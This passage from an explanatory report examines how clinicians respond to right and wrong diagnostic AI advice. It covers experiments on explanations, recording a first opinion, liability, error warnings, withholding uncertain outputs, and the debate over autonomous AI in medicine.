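Local explanations clearly helped when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw the boxes also accepted the AI's advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes seem to have made them rely on the AI more in general without helping them spot mistakes. Even so, if these percentages are accurate, local explanations would lead to fewer total errors unless the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

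Physicians had very low accuracy when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Case difficulty can't explain the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, because each X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. On one X-ray, 97% of physicians diagnosed a collapsed lung when the AI named it, but only 26% did when the AI reported pneumonia. No physicians read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice misleading. The AI's diagnosis was also already filled in for physicians to accept, edit or discard, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

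Physicians did not seem to notice that the explanations influenced them. Those who saw boxes did not find the advice more useful, or feel more confident in their diagnoses, than those who saw typical examples.

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested software that showed physicians the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays from other patients in whom doctors had confirmed that disease. If the AI reported fluid around the lung, a physician could check whether her patient's X-ray looked like the four examples. The 69 participants each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each of four kinds of help. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

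| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, adding examples raised accuracy by five percentage points when the advice was right and made no difference when it was wrong. That gain could be due to chance, because there were so few answers for each kind of help. The 70% that Solomon and colleagues describe as the overall accuracy with examples covers only the X-rays on which the AI was right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about 55% with examples and 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone.

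This experiment provides little evidence on whether examples help clinicians resist wrong advice. On the X-rays where the AI was wrong, physicians did no worse with its advice than without it, but they got only 24% of those X-rays right by themselves, so the advice could change few correct answers to wrong ones. Testing whether examples help would take cases that clinicians can usually get right alone.

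### Recording an opinion first

A hospital could require clinicians to record their own opinion before the software shows its output, so they have something to compare the advice with. Lay people in the skin-disease study by Xu and colleagues deferred less to the AI when they decided first, but the evidence for clinicians comes mainly from comparing separate experiments.

| Experiment | When clinicians gave their first answer | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Errors corrected when the AI was right | Error rate before and after AI |
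|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | Moments before | 86% | 10% | 36% → 35% |
| The 2024 melanoma study | At least two weeks before | 56% | 55% | 34% → 27% |
| CORA, dermatology questions | Moments before | 65% | 64% | 29% → 17% |

The CORA experiment casts some doubt on the earlier explanation that committing to an answer makes clinicians ignore advice in general. The physicians in CORA had also just committed to an answer, yet they accepted correct advice more often than the clinicians in the melanoma study did.

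CORA may have been more persuasive because it gave physicians evidence to check. The dermatologists in Küper's study saw only the AI's rating on a scale, whereas CORA's users had to read and judge the cited passages before deciding. The tasks also differed, since a textbook passage can settle a question about treatment but can't show whether a particular mole is malignant. If the evidence made the difference, clinicians can record their own opinion first and still benefit from right advice. But CORA's users gave up about a third of their right answers when its advice was wrong, so this safeguard is far from complete.

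Looking at the image first may not be enough. Physicians in the experiment with local and global explanations had to open each X-ray before they could see the advice, but they didn't have to record an opinion first. When the advice was wrong, only a quarter of their diagnoses were right.

Recording an opinion also takes time, and the time spent per prevented error rises as the AI improves. Suppose recording an opinion adds 20 seconds to each scan and prevents one induced error in every 500 scans. Radiologists then spend nearly three hours to prevent each error. If a new version of the software makes half as many mistakes and everything else stays the same, that rises to more than five and a half hours. This may still be worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer, but less so for a minor finding.

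### Legal pressure to agree

A recorded first opinion may also protect a radiologist in court. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and the more detailed preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describe an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan showed a bleed. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

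Mock jurors considered a story that had two versions. In one, a radiologist read a scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. The jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after a single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an earlier experiment with a similar story. Mock jurors blamed the radiologist slightly less when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that they were even more lenient when told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong.

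| Situation | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Earlier experiment: no AI | 56% |
| Earlier experiment: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| Earlier experiment: AI also missed it, and jurors knew its false omission rate | About 33% |
| Later experiment: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| Later experiment: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read the scan first without AI | 53% |

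These results suggest that a radiologist who dismisses an AI's alarm takes a greater legal risk than one who works without AI. That gives her a reason to accept alarms even when she thinks they are false. This may explain why the radiologists in Bernstein's study agreed with more false alarms when they expected the AI's findings to stay on file. Accepting a false alarm can also harm a patient, for instance if it leads a doctor to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from someone who needs it. The experiment with jurors did not cover that kind of harm.

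The pressure is different when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong "normal" result seems to face no more blame than one who misses a bleed without AI, and perhaps less if the jury hears that such results are rarely wrong. Telling juries the AI's error rate may be fair to radiologists, but it could also lower their legal risk if they accept a "normal" result without much checking.

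Recording an opinion first seems to remove most of the extra penalty jurors impose for overruling a correct alarm, so it might make radiologists more willing to reject false alarms, though nobody in the experiment read a scan. The radiologist in the story missed the same bleed in both versions, so the experiment couldn't show whether reading first catches more errors. The two versions differed in the number of readings as well as their order, so jurors may have been rewarding extra effort. A radiologist who wanted only the legal protection could also record a hurried first opinion.

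Bernstein, who also led the chest radiograph study on record-keeping, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice will take longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. He thinks each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability. Real juries also hear experts and discuss the case, so the percentages show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

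### Warnings about errors

Telling users that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with lay people. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A fictitious AI labeled 60 pictures and got 10 wrong, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

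The first experiment involved 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some received no figure. The other two experiments, with adults recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

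| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | About 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest errors. They did significantly better than students given no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. Vicente and Matute still recommend highlighting the error rate. They cite two earlier experiments on the same choice of wording, only one of which found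 that it mattered.

The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who had no AI. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used AI, while the warned group did not. This suggests the warning helped people avoid learning the AI's mistake, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

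Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not protect people from its errors either. In the first experiment, the students who received no figure later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was 17%), yet they followed its wrong advice most often. People can't use a figure for the whole system to work out which recommendations to doubt.

The warnings did no visible harm when the AI was right, since participants made few errors on those pictures whatever they had read. But the task was so easy that they barely needed help. Warnings could do more harm when clinicians depend on the AI to correct their own mistakes. Vicente and Matute also cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

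### Withholding uncertain outputs

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Many systems calculate a score between 0 and 1 before giving a diagnosis. A score near 0 or 1 usually means that the case resembles clear examples from training, while a score in between often means that it doesn't. If clinicians do better alone when the score falls within a certain range, the software could withhold its advice in those cases. The clinician would still make every decision, unlike in a scheme that assigns some cases to the AI and others to a clinician.

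An experiment published in 2023 estimated what such a rule might achieve. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI gave a diagnosis and a colour-coded confidence level. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's right and wrong answers and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low.

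With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, higher than the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. In 8,000 readings, they corrected 833 errors and made 132 induced errors. When the AI was right and their unaided diagnosis had been wrong, they reached the right diagnosis with AI 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong and their unaided diagnosis had been right, they still gave the right diagnosis about 76% of the time. Few experiments have found clinicians so good at telling right advice from wrong. The confidence levels may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without them. The clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them at all.

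Most of the AI's benefit came from scores near 0 or 1. When the score was between about 0.05 and 0.53, clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict how likely the AI was to correct or mislead a clinician at each score, accounting for the difficulty of the scan and the clinician's training. Their rule was to hide the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct.

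They then simulated a third round of readings, using the clinician's unaided diagnosis where the rule would have hidden the AI's output and the diagnosis made with AI everywhere else. They estimated that the rule would reduce the 132 induced errors by 55, or 41.7%.

Total errors would fall by less, because hiding the AI's outputs also removes some corrections. For example, if the hidden outputs would have caused 55 errors and corrected 40, hiding them would prevent only 15 errors overall. Even if no corrections were lost, total errors would fall from 290 to 235 in 8,000 readings, or from 3.6% to 2.9%.

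The estimate may also be too optimistic. The researchers used the same readings to find the misleading scores and to calculate the benefit of hiding them, so the rule would probably do less well on new scans. They also assumed that clinicians would read a scan with a hidden output just as they read one without AI. But clinicians who saw a blank screen would know that the AI was unsure, so they might look more carefully. Or they might do worse than they did before they had AI because they had become used to its help, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists on days without AI.

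The right range also depends on who uses the software. In this experiment, sports medicine experts were right on 96.5% of scans without AI, while orthopaedic doctors without that training were right on 79%. A doubtful output that would only distract an expert might still be better than the other doctor's guess. A hospital would need to recalculate the range after each software update, because the new version may make mistakes at different scores.

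Withholding doubtful outputs can't protect clinicians from wrong answers the AI gives with high confidence. In the simulation, the other 77 induced errors remained because the AI's scores were in the range that the rule would still have shown.

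## When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

When an AI system is more accurate than the clinicians who use it, a hospital could let it decide alone instead of having it advise them. Letting clinicians overrule the AI is more accurate than using the AI alone only if their overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the clinician recognises and corrects half of the AI's mistakes. The table shows how many of the AI's right answers she can wrongly overrule, per 10,000 patients, before there are more errors in total than if the AI had decided alone.

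| AI accuracy | AI mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she can spoil | Share of the AI's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05% |

With the 99.9% accurate system, one wrong override for every 2,000 right answers would cancel out everything she had corrected.

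In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians made more errors with the AI's advice than the AI alone would have made. The AI was right on 1,212 of the 1,508 diagnoses and wrong on 296. With its advice, the clinicians were right on 101 of the 296 diagnoses it got wrong, but wrong on 218 of the 1,212 it got right. They made 413 errors in total, 96 fewer than without the AI but 117 more than the AI alone.

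### Combinations compared with the AI alone

Several of the experiments described earlier allow the same comparison.

| Experiment | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 64% | 79% | 65% |
| The 2024 melanoma study | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| CORA, dermatology questions | 71% | 88% | 83% |
| Yi and colleagues, eardrum images, professors | 79% | 95% | 90% |
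| The 2023 knee MRI experiment | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Rozwag and colleagues, children's elbows, better model | 86% | 83% | 88% |

In the first four experiments, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI would have done alone. In the knee and elbow experiments, clinicians using the AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The knee model was more accurate than the clinicians who used it, so clinicians can improve even on a more accurate AI if they are good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the CORA and eardrum studies are recent, and the other systems are now old.

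Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to gain when the people were better and to lose when the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who reads X-rays better than the software can often see when the software has misread one.

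That average is a rough guide to a hospital today, because most of the experiments predate current language models and many had nothing to do with medicine. The benchmark also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever was inflated by chance.

Later clinical evidence is consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone in studies that tested both. They call the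 evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes all 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and disputes the pessimistic reading. It argues that the human–AI combinations did badly because the experiments did too little to account for how people learn to work with an AI. Someone who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong can't learn when to overrule it. This is a fair criticism, but clinicians often get little feedback in practice either. And in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians still believed the AI's meaningless labels after seeing every patient's outcome.

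### Two opinions from the same X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) investigates why radiologists gain so little from an AI that is more accurate than most of them. The results here come from the November 2025 revision of this working paper, which has not been peer reviewed. The experimental data, which Martin later analysed, came from 227 radiologists and 324 Stanford patients.

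The radiologists saw each chest X-ray with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the image. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: shadowing in the lungs and abnormalities in the central chest, including the heart. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

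The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their estimates came no closer to the experts' answer. Clinical history did bring their estimates 4% closer to that answer, so the radiologists could use information that the AI didn't have.

Although the AI had no effect on average, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with it when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the scale. It also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure without it, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

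To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model is

log(final odds) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

where the strength of the evidence is also a logarithm. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1. She would also count only what the AI adds to her own reading of the image.

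The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. In their model, automation neglect alone can't make decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little, but in the right direction, changes her decision only when a perfect reasoner would have changed it too.

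The harm came from a form of the correlation neglect described earlier, since the radiologists' own readings and the AI's predictions came largely from the same images. This neglect can even lead a radiologist to change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have shadowing in their lungs, and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Someone who hasn't seen the X-ray should raise their estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow would expect the AI to give a higher number, so she should lower her estimate slightly. If she overlooks the correlation, she may raise it instead.

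When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the model of a perfect reasoner lowered them. The table groups the radiologists' assessments by the effect that ignoring the overlap should have had. A negative number means the AI brought the estimate closer to the experts' answer.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Actual change, in percentage points | Change for a perfect reasoner |
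|---|---|---|---|
| She moves in the right direction and not too far | 25% | −11.1 | −23.8 |
| She moves in the right direction but possibly too far | 54% | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| She moves in the wrong direction | 22% | +4.3 | −8.3 |

The gains and losses cancel almost exactly when weighted by how often they occurred. A perfect reasoner would have been about eight points closer to the experts' answer on average. That is a large improvement, given that the radiologists' estimates were typically 22 points away.

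The details are less certain than the main result. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered their method for choosing between models. The "correct" answers are also opinions, but using different definitions of the correct answer didn't change the overall pattern. The radiologists had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output beforehand, and more training might reduce both mistakes.

Overlap also limits what any combination can achieve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best combination of the radiologist's report and the AI's prediction would have raised the AUC from 0.85 to only 0.88. By contrast, analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which people and AI made different mistakes, so each could compensate for the other's. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by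 Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Neither study shows that a physician who sees the AI's answer will know when to overrule it.

### Assigning cases to the AI or to a clinician

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, a hospital might do better by keeping the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to estimate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI should decide each case, given the AI's prediction.

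When the AI is confident that nothing is wrong, seeing its prediction improves radiologists' judgement, but the AI alone does even better. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them worse. So a radiologist using AI is rarely the best choice. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI assistance.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI also depends on the cost of missing a disease. For shadowing in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should decide about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would produce better decisions than having radiologists read everything, and would save about $5 of their time per case. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would work with the AI much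 more often, so the argument for separating radiologists from the AI depends on the mistakes they make now.

These figures come from a calculation, and no hospital in the study divided cases between the AI and radiologists in this way. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only those that were difficult for the AI. Dividing the cases also goes further than withholding doubtful AI outputs, because the AI would make some decisions alone.

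*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of work outside medicine. An AI and lay people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by a language model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, even though the people were less accurate overall.

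Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised the figure to 91.3%. After more practice, people no longer benefited from this help, and versions that included the AI's verdict made them less accurate. A hospital would therefore have to keep checking which arrangement worked best. The confidence threshold was also chosen using the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

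The MASAI mammography trial divided work between AI and radiologists more cautiously, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read each of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Radiologists made about 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

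The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Among about 53,000 women in each group, screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. Another 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. These counts give the sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% reported earlier. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between rounds, and that reduction could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Even so, the trial is good evidence that the software can eliminate nearly half the readings without increasing the number of cancers that appear between rounds.

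In the MASAI trial, radiologists who worked with the AI's output found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. This suggests that Agarwal's conclusion about having radiologists and AI work separately may not apply everywhere. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group relied on the software alone.

### Better diagnosis and patients' health

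A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. Hindustan Times describes a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

One possible explanation is that most patients would have received suitable treatment anyway, or would have recovered without it. Other patients may not have been able to get the treatment the better diagnosis called for. The effect may also have been real but too small to detect.

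Suppose AI reduces the share of wrong diagnoses from 20% to 15%, and treatment fails for 4% of patients with a right diagnosis and 8% of those with a wrong one. The overall failure rate would fall only from 4.8% to 4.6%. A trial would need about 175,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that better diagnosis is useless, but a gain in diagnostic accuracy may not produce a similar gain in health.

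In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, Ranji explains that hospitals have long measured processes associated with good outcomes. A correct diagnosis is one such process. He thinks hospitals' experience with quality improvement gives reason for caution about claims that AI will provide better care.

### The dispute over autonomous AI

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose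 skills. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some of this work by 2030.

Their most important claim for hospitals is that asking physicians to correct a more accurate AI will usually make its results worse. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. He says that as the AI improves, a physician's correction becomes more likely to be the mistake. The table at the start of this section supports this reasoning for any physician who can't identify the AI's errors very reliably. The medical news service epocrates lists some of the article's evidence, including a study in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%.

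"Worse" here means worse than the AI alone. In the melanoma study, clinicians using AI made more errors than the AI would have made, but fewer than they had made without it. If the AI improved and the clinicians responded as before, they would make even fewer errors, though the gap between them and the AI would grow. The article gives a reason to consider removing the physician from some decisions, but it doesn't suggest that physicians with better AI will make more errors than they do today.

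When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, their input makes its results worse on average, but not always. The clinicians in the knee MRI experiment improved the AI's results.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the opposite position. In June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* article are simulations and were not blinded, and that some don't support its thesis. He also cites a 2026 study that found most patients can't communicate effectively with language models in practice. An AI that correctly diagnoses a well-written case may do much worse if the patient leaves out an important symptom.

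The cardiologist Eric Topol calls the claim that AI may outperform doctors unproven, because the studies didn't test real-world medicine. Hindustan Times reports that in a newer test, an autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians, but the cases were simulated health records.

Emanuel agrees that only a few studies took place in real clinics. He told Southwick that the lack of regulation and of rules on liability and payment is holding back the necessary trials. He also points out that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the article is a forecast of the next four years.

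Whyte's objection shows that the article's thesis is unproven, but not that physicians improve a superior AI's decisions. Much of the evidence for physician-AI teams also comes from reader studies and written cases. Only trials with an AI-alone group can settle the question, and a hospital could run one safely by having physicians review the AI's decisions before anyone acted on them.

Whyte also argues that medicine involves more than the tasks in these studies. Wachter (2026) argues this more narrowly in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. He accepts that AI will eventually be able to turn a confusing real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors had thought only humans could do. But he thinks the *JAMA* article neglects much of what physicians offer beyond choosing a diagnosis and treatment. According to TecnoAndroid, he compares doctors to doormen, who kept their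 jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also did many other things for residents. This argument is a good reason to expect that patients will still want doctors, but not a reason to let doctors overrule the AI's diagnosis. A doctor can explain a prognosis or discuss a patient's wishes without doing so.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online using AI. The AMA represents physicians. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, but this doesn't show whether that would be safer.

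### Patients unlike those the AI learned from

The best argument for keeping a physician involved is that some patients differ from those in the AI's training data. When a surgeon removes a lung, for example, the space gradually fills with fluid and looks white on an X-ray. Software trained on few such patients might report a disease with high confidence. A radiologist who knows about the operation would recognise the appearance immediately. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also benefited from clinical history that the AI didn't have.

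A physician who reviews every AI output may still miss the AI's errors. In Jabbour's study, for example, clinicians became less accurate when a biased model misjudged a whole group of patients. Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that patients can't depend on the clinician as a failsafe, and that relying on her shifts responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor. If software flags a thyroid nodule that a specialist considers a harmless cyst, she has to document and justify her decision not to biopsy it, and she bears the blame if the software turns out to be right.

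A hospital can address part of the problem by deciding in advance which patients the AI shouldn't handle. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients belong to a group that is unfamiliar to the AI. The AI is right for only 70% of that group and 99% of the other patients, while a physician is right for 85% of both.

| Arrangement | Errors in the unfamiliar group | Total errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
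| The AI decides every case | 6 | 15.8 |
| The physician decides for the unfamiliar group, the AI for everyone else | 3 | 12.8 |
| The physician reviews every case, corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers | about 3 | 17.7 |

Sending only the unfamiliar patients to the physician halves the number of errors in their care and results in the fewest errors overall. Having her review every case protects those patients about as well, but among ordinary patients, she harms more by wrongly overriding the AI than she saves.

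Separating patients in advance works only for groups that someone has already identified. If the AI fails on a kind of patient nobody has thought of, a physician who examines that patient may be the only person able to notice. Physicians would also need enough practice to recognize such failures. Emanuel himself says hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack disables their computers, but doctors would get less practice maintaining those skills if the AI handled all the ordinary cases.

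## How to test for harm that average accuracy hides

Comparing clinicians' average accuracy with and without AI shows only how many more errors the AI corrected than it caused. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points, the AI may have corrected 100 errors in every 1,000 cases and caused none, or it may have corrected 160 and caused 60. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided about each patient without the AI.

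### Designing the study

Suppose researchers want to test software that marks nodules on chest CTs. They could proceed as follows.

1. They choose scans for which a biopsy or later scans have settled the correct answer, and note each patient's age, sex and other conditions.
2. Each radiologist reads every scan once with the AI and once without, at least a month apart. Half of them start with the AI, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.
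3. The radiologists read some of the scans a third time, again without the AI.
4. The researchers count corrected errors on the scans the AI got right, and induced errors and false confirmations on the scans it got wrong.
5. They weight each error by how much harm it would probably do, using weights they chose before seeing the results.
6. They report the results separately for each patient group and for more and less skilled radiologists.

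The third reading, a repeat without AI, measures how often radiologists change their answers for no particular reason. In the melanoma study, clinicians abandoned 7% of their correct diagnoses even though the AI agreed with them. If radiologists abandon correct answers at the same rate without AI, they will lose about four of every 60 regardless of the AI's advice. The researchers should subtract those four from the correct answers lost after wrong advice before attributing the rest to the advice.

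In a simpler design, radiologists commit to an answer just before they see the AI's. This also provides a baseline of decisions that the AI has not influenced, which von Felten and colleagues say every such study needs. But committing to an answer may make people more resistant to advice, so if the hospital plans to show the AI's marks from the start, this design could underestimate the number of errors the AI induces.

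### Two reliance rates

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, the two rates named in the opening section. The formulas below give these rates plainer names.

Adoption of right advice = corrected errors / cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right

Resistance to wrong advice = correct answers kept / cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

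The next table applies them to 1,000 invented yes-or-no readings with each of two systems. Both systems are right 90% of the time, and the clinicians are right 80% of the time on their own. The systems differ only in how they present their advice.

| First opinion and AI output | Final decision | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | 740 | 740 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | Right (corrected error) | 112 | 136 |
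| Clinician wrong, AI right | Wrong | 48 | 24 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | Right | 48 | 24 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | Wrong (induced error) | 12 | 36 |
| Both wrong | Wrong (false confirmation) | 40 | 40 |
| Assisted accuracy | | 90% | 90% |
| Adoption of right advice | | 112/160 = 70% | 136/160 = 85% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | | 48/60 = 80% | 24/60 = 40% |

Assisted accuracy is 90% with either system, but system B induces three times as many errors as system A. It offsets the additional errors by correcting 24 more than system A does. A clinician who copied every AI answer would also be right 90% of the time, but with 60 induced errors.

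Which system is safer depends on the kinds of error each makes. Suppose a missed disease is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If half the induced errors are missed diseases and all the uncorrected ones are false alarms, system A does as much harm as 114 false alarms and system B as much as 222, not counting the 40 shared mistakes. If instead half the uncorrected errors are missed diseases and all the induced ones are false alarms, the totals are 276 for system A and 168 for system B. Researchers who chose the weights after seeing the results could make either system look better.

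A study that reports only one of the two rates can also mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted right advice more often when explanations included example cases than when they showed only which features had influenced the AI. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

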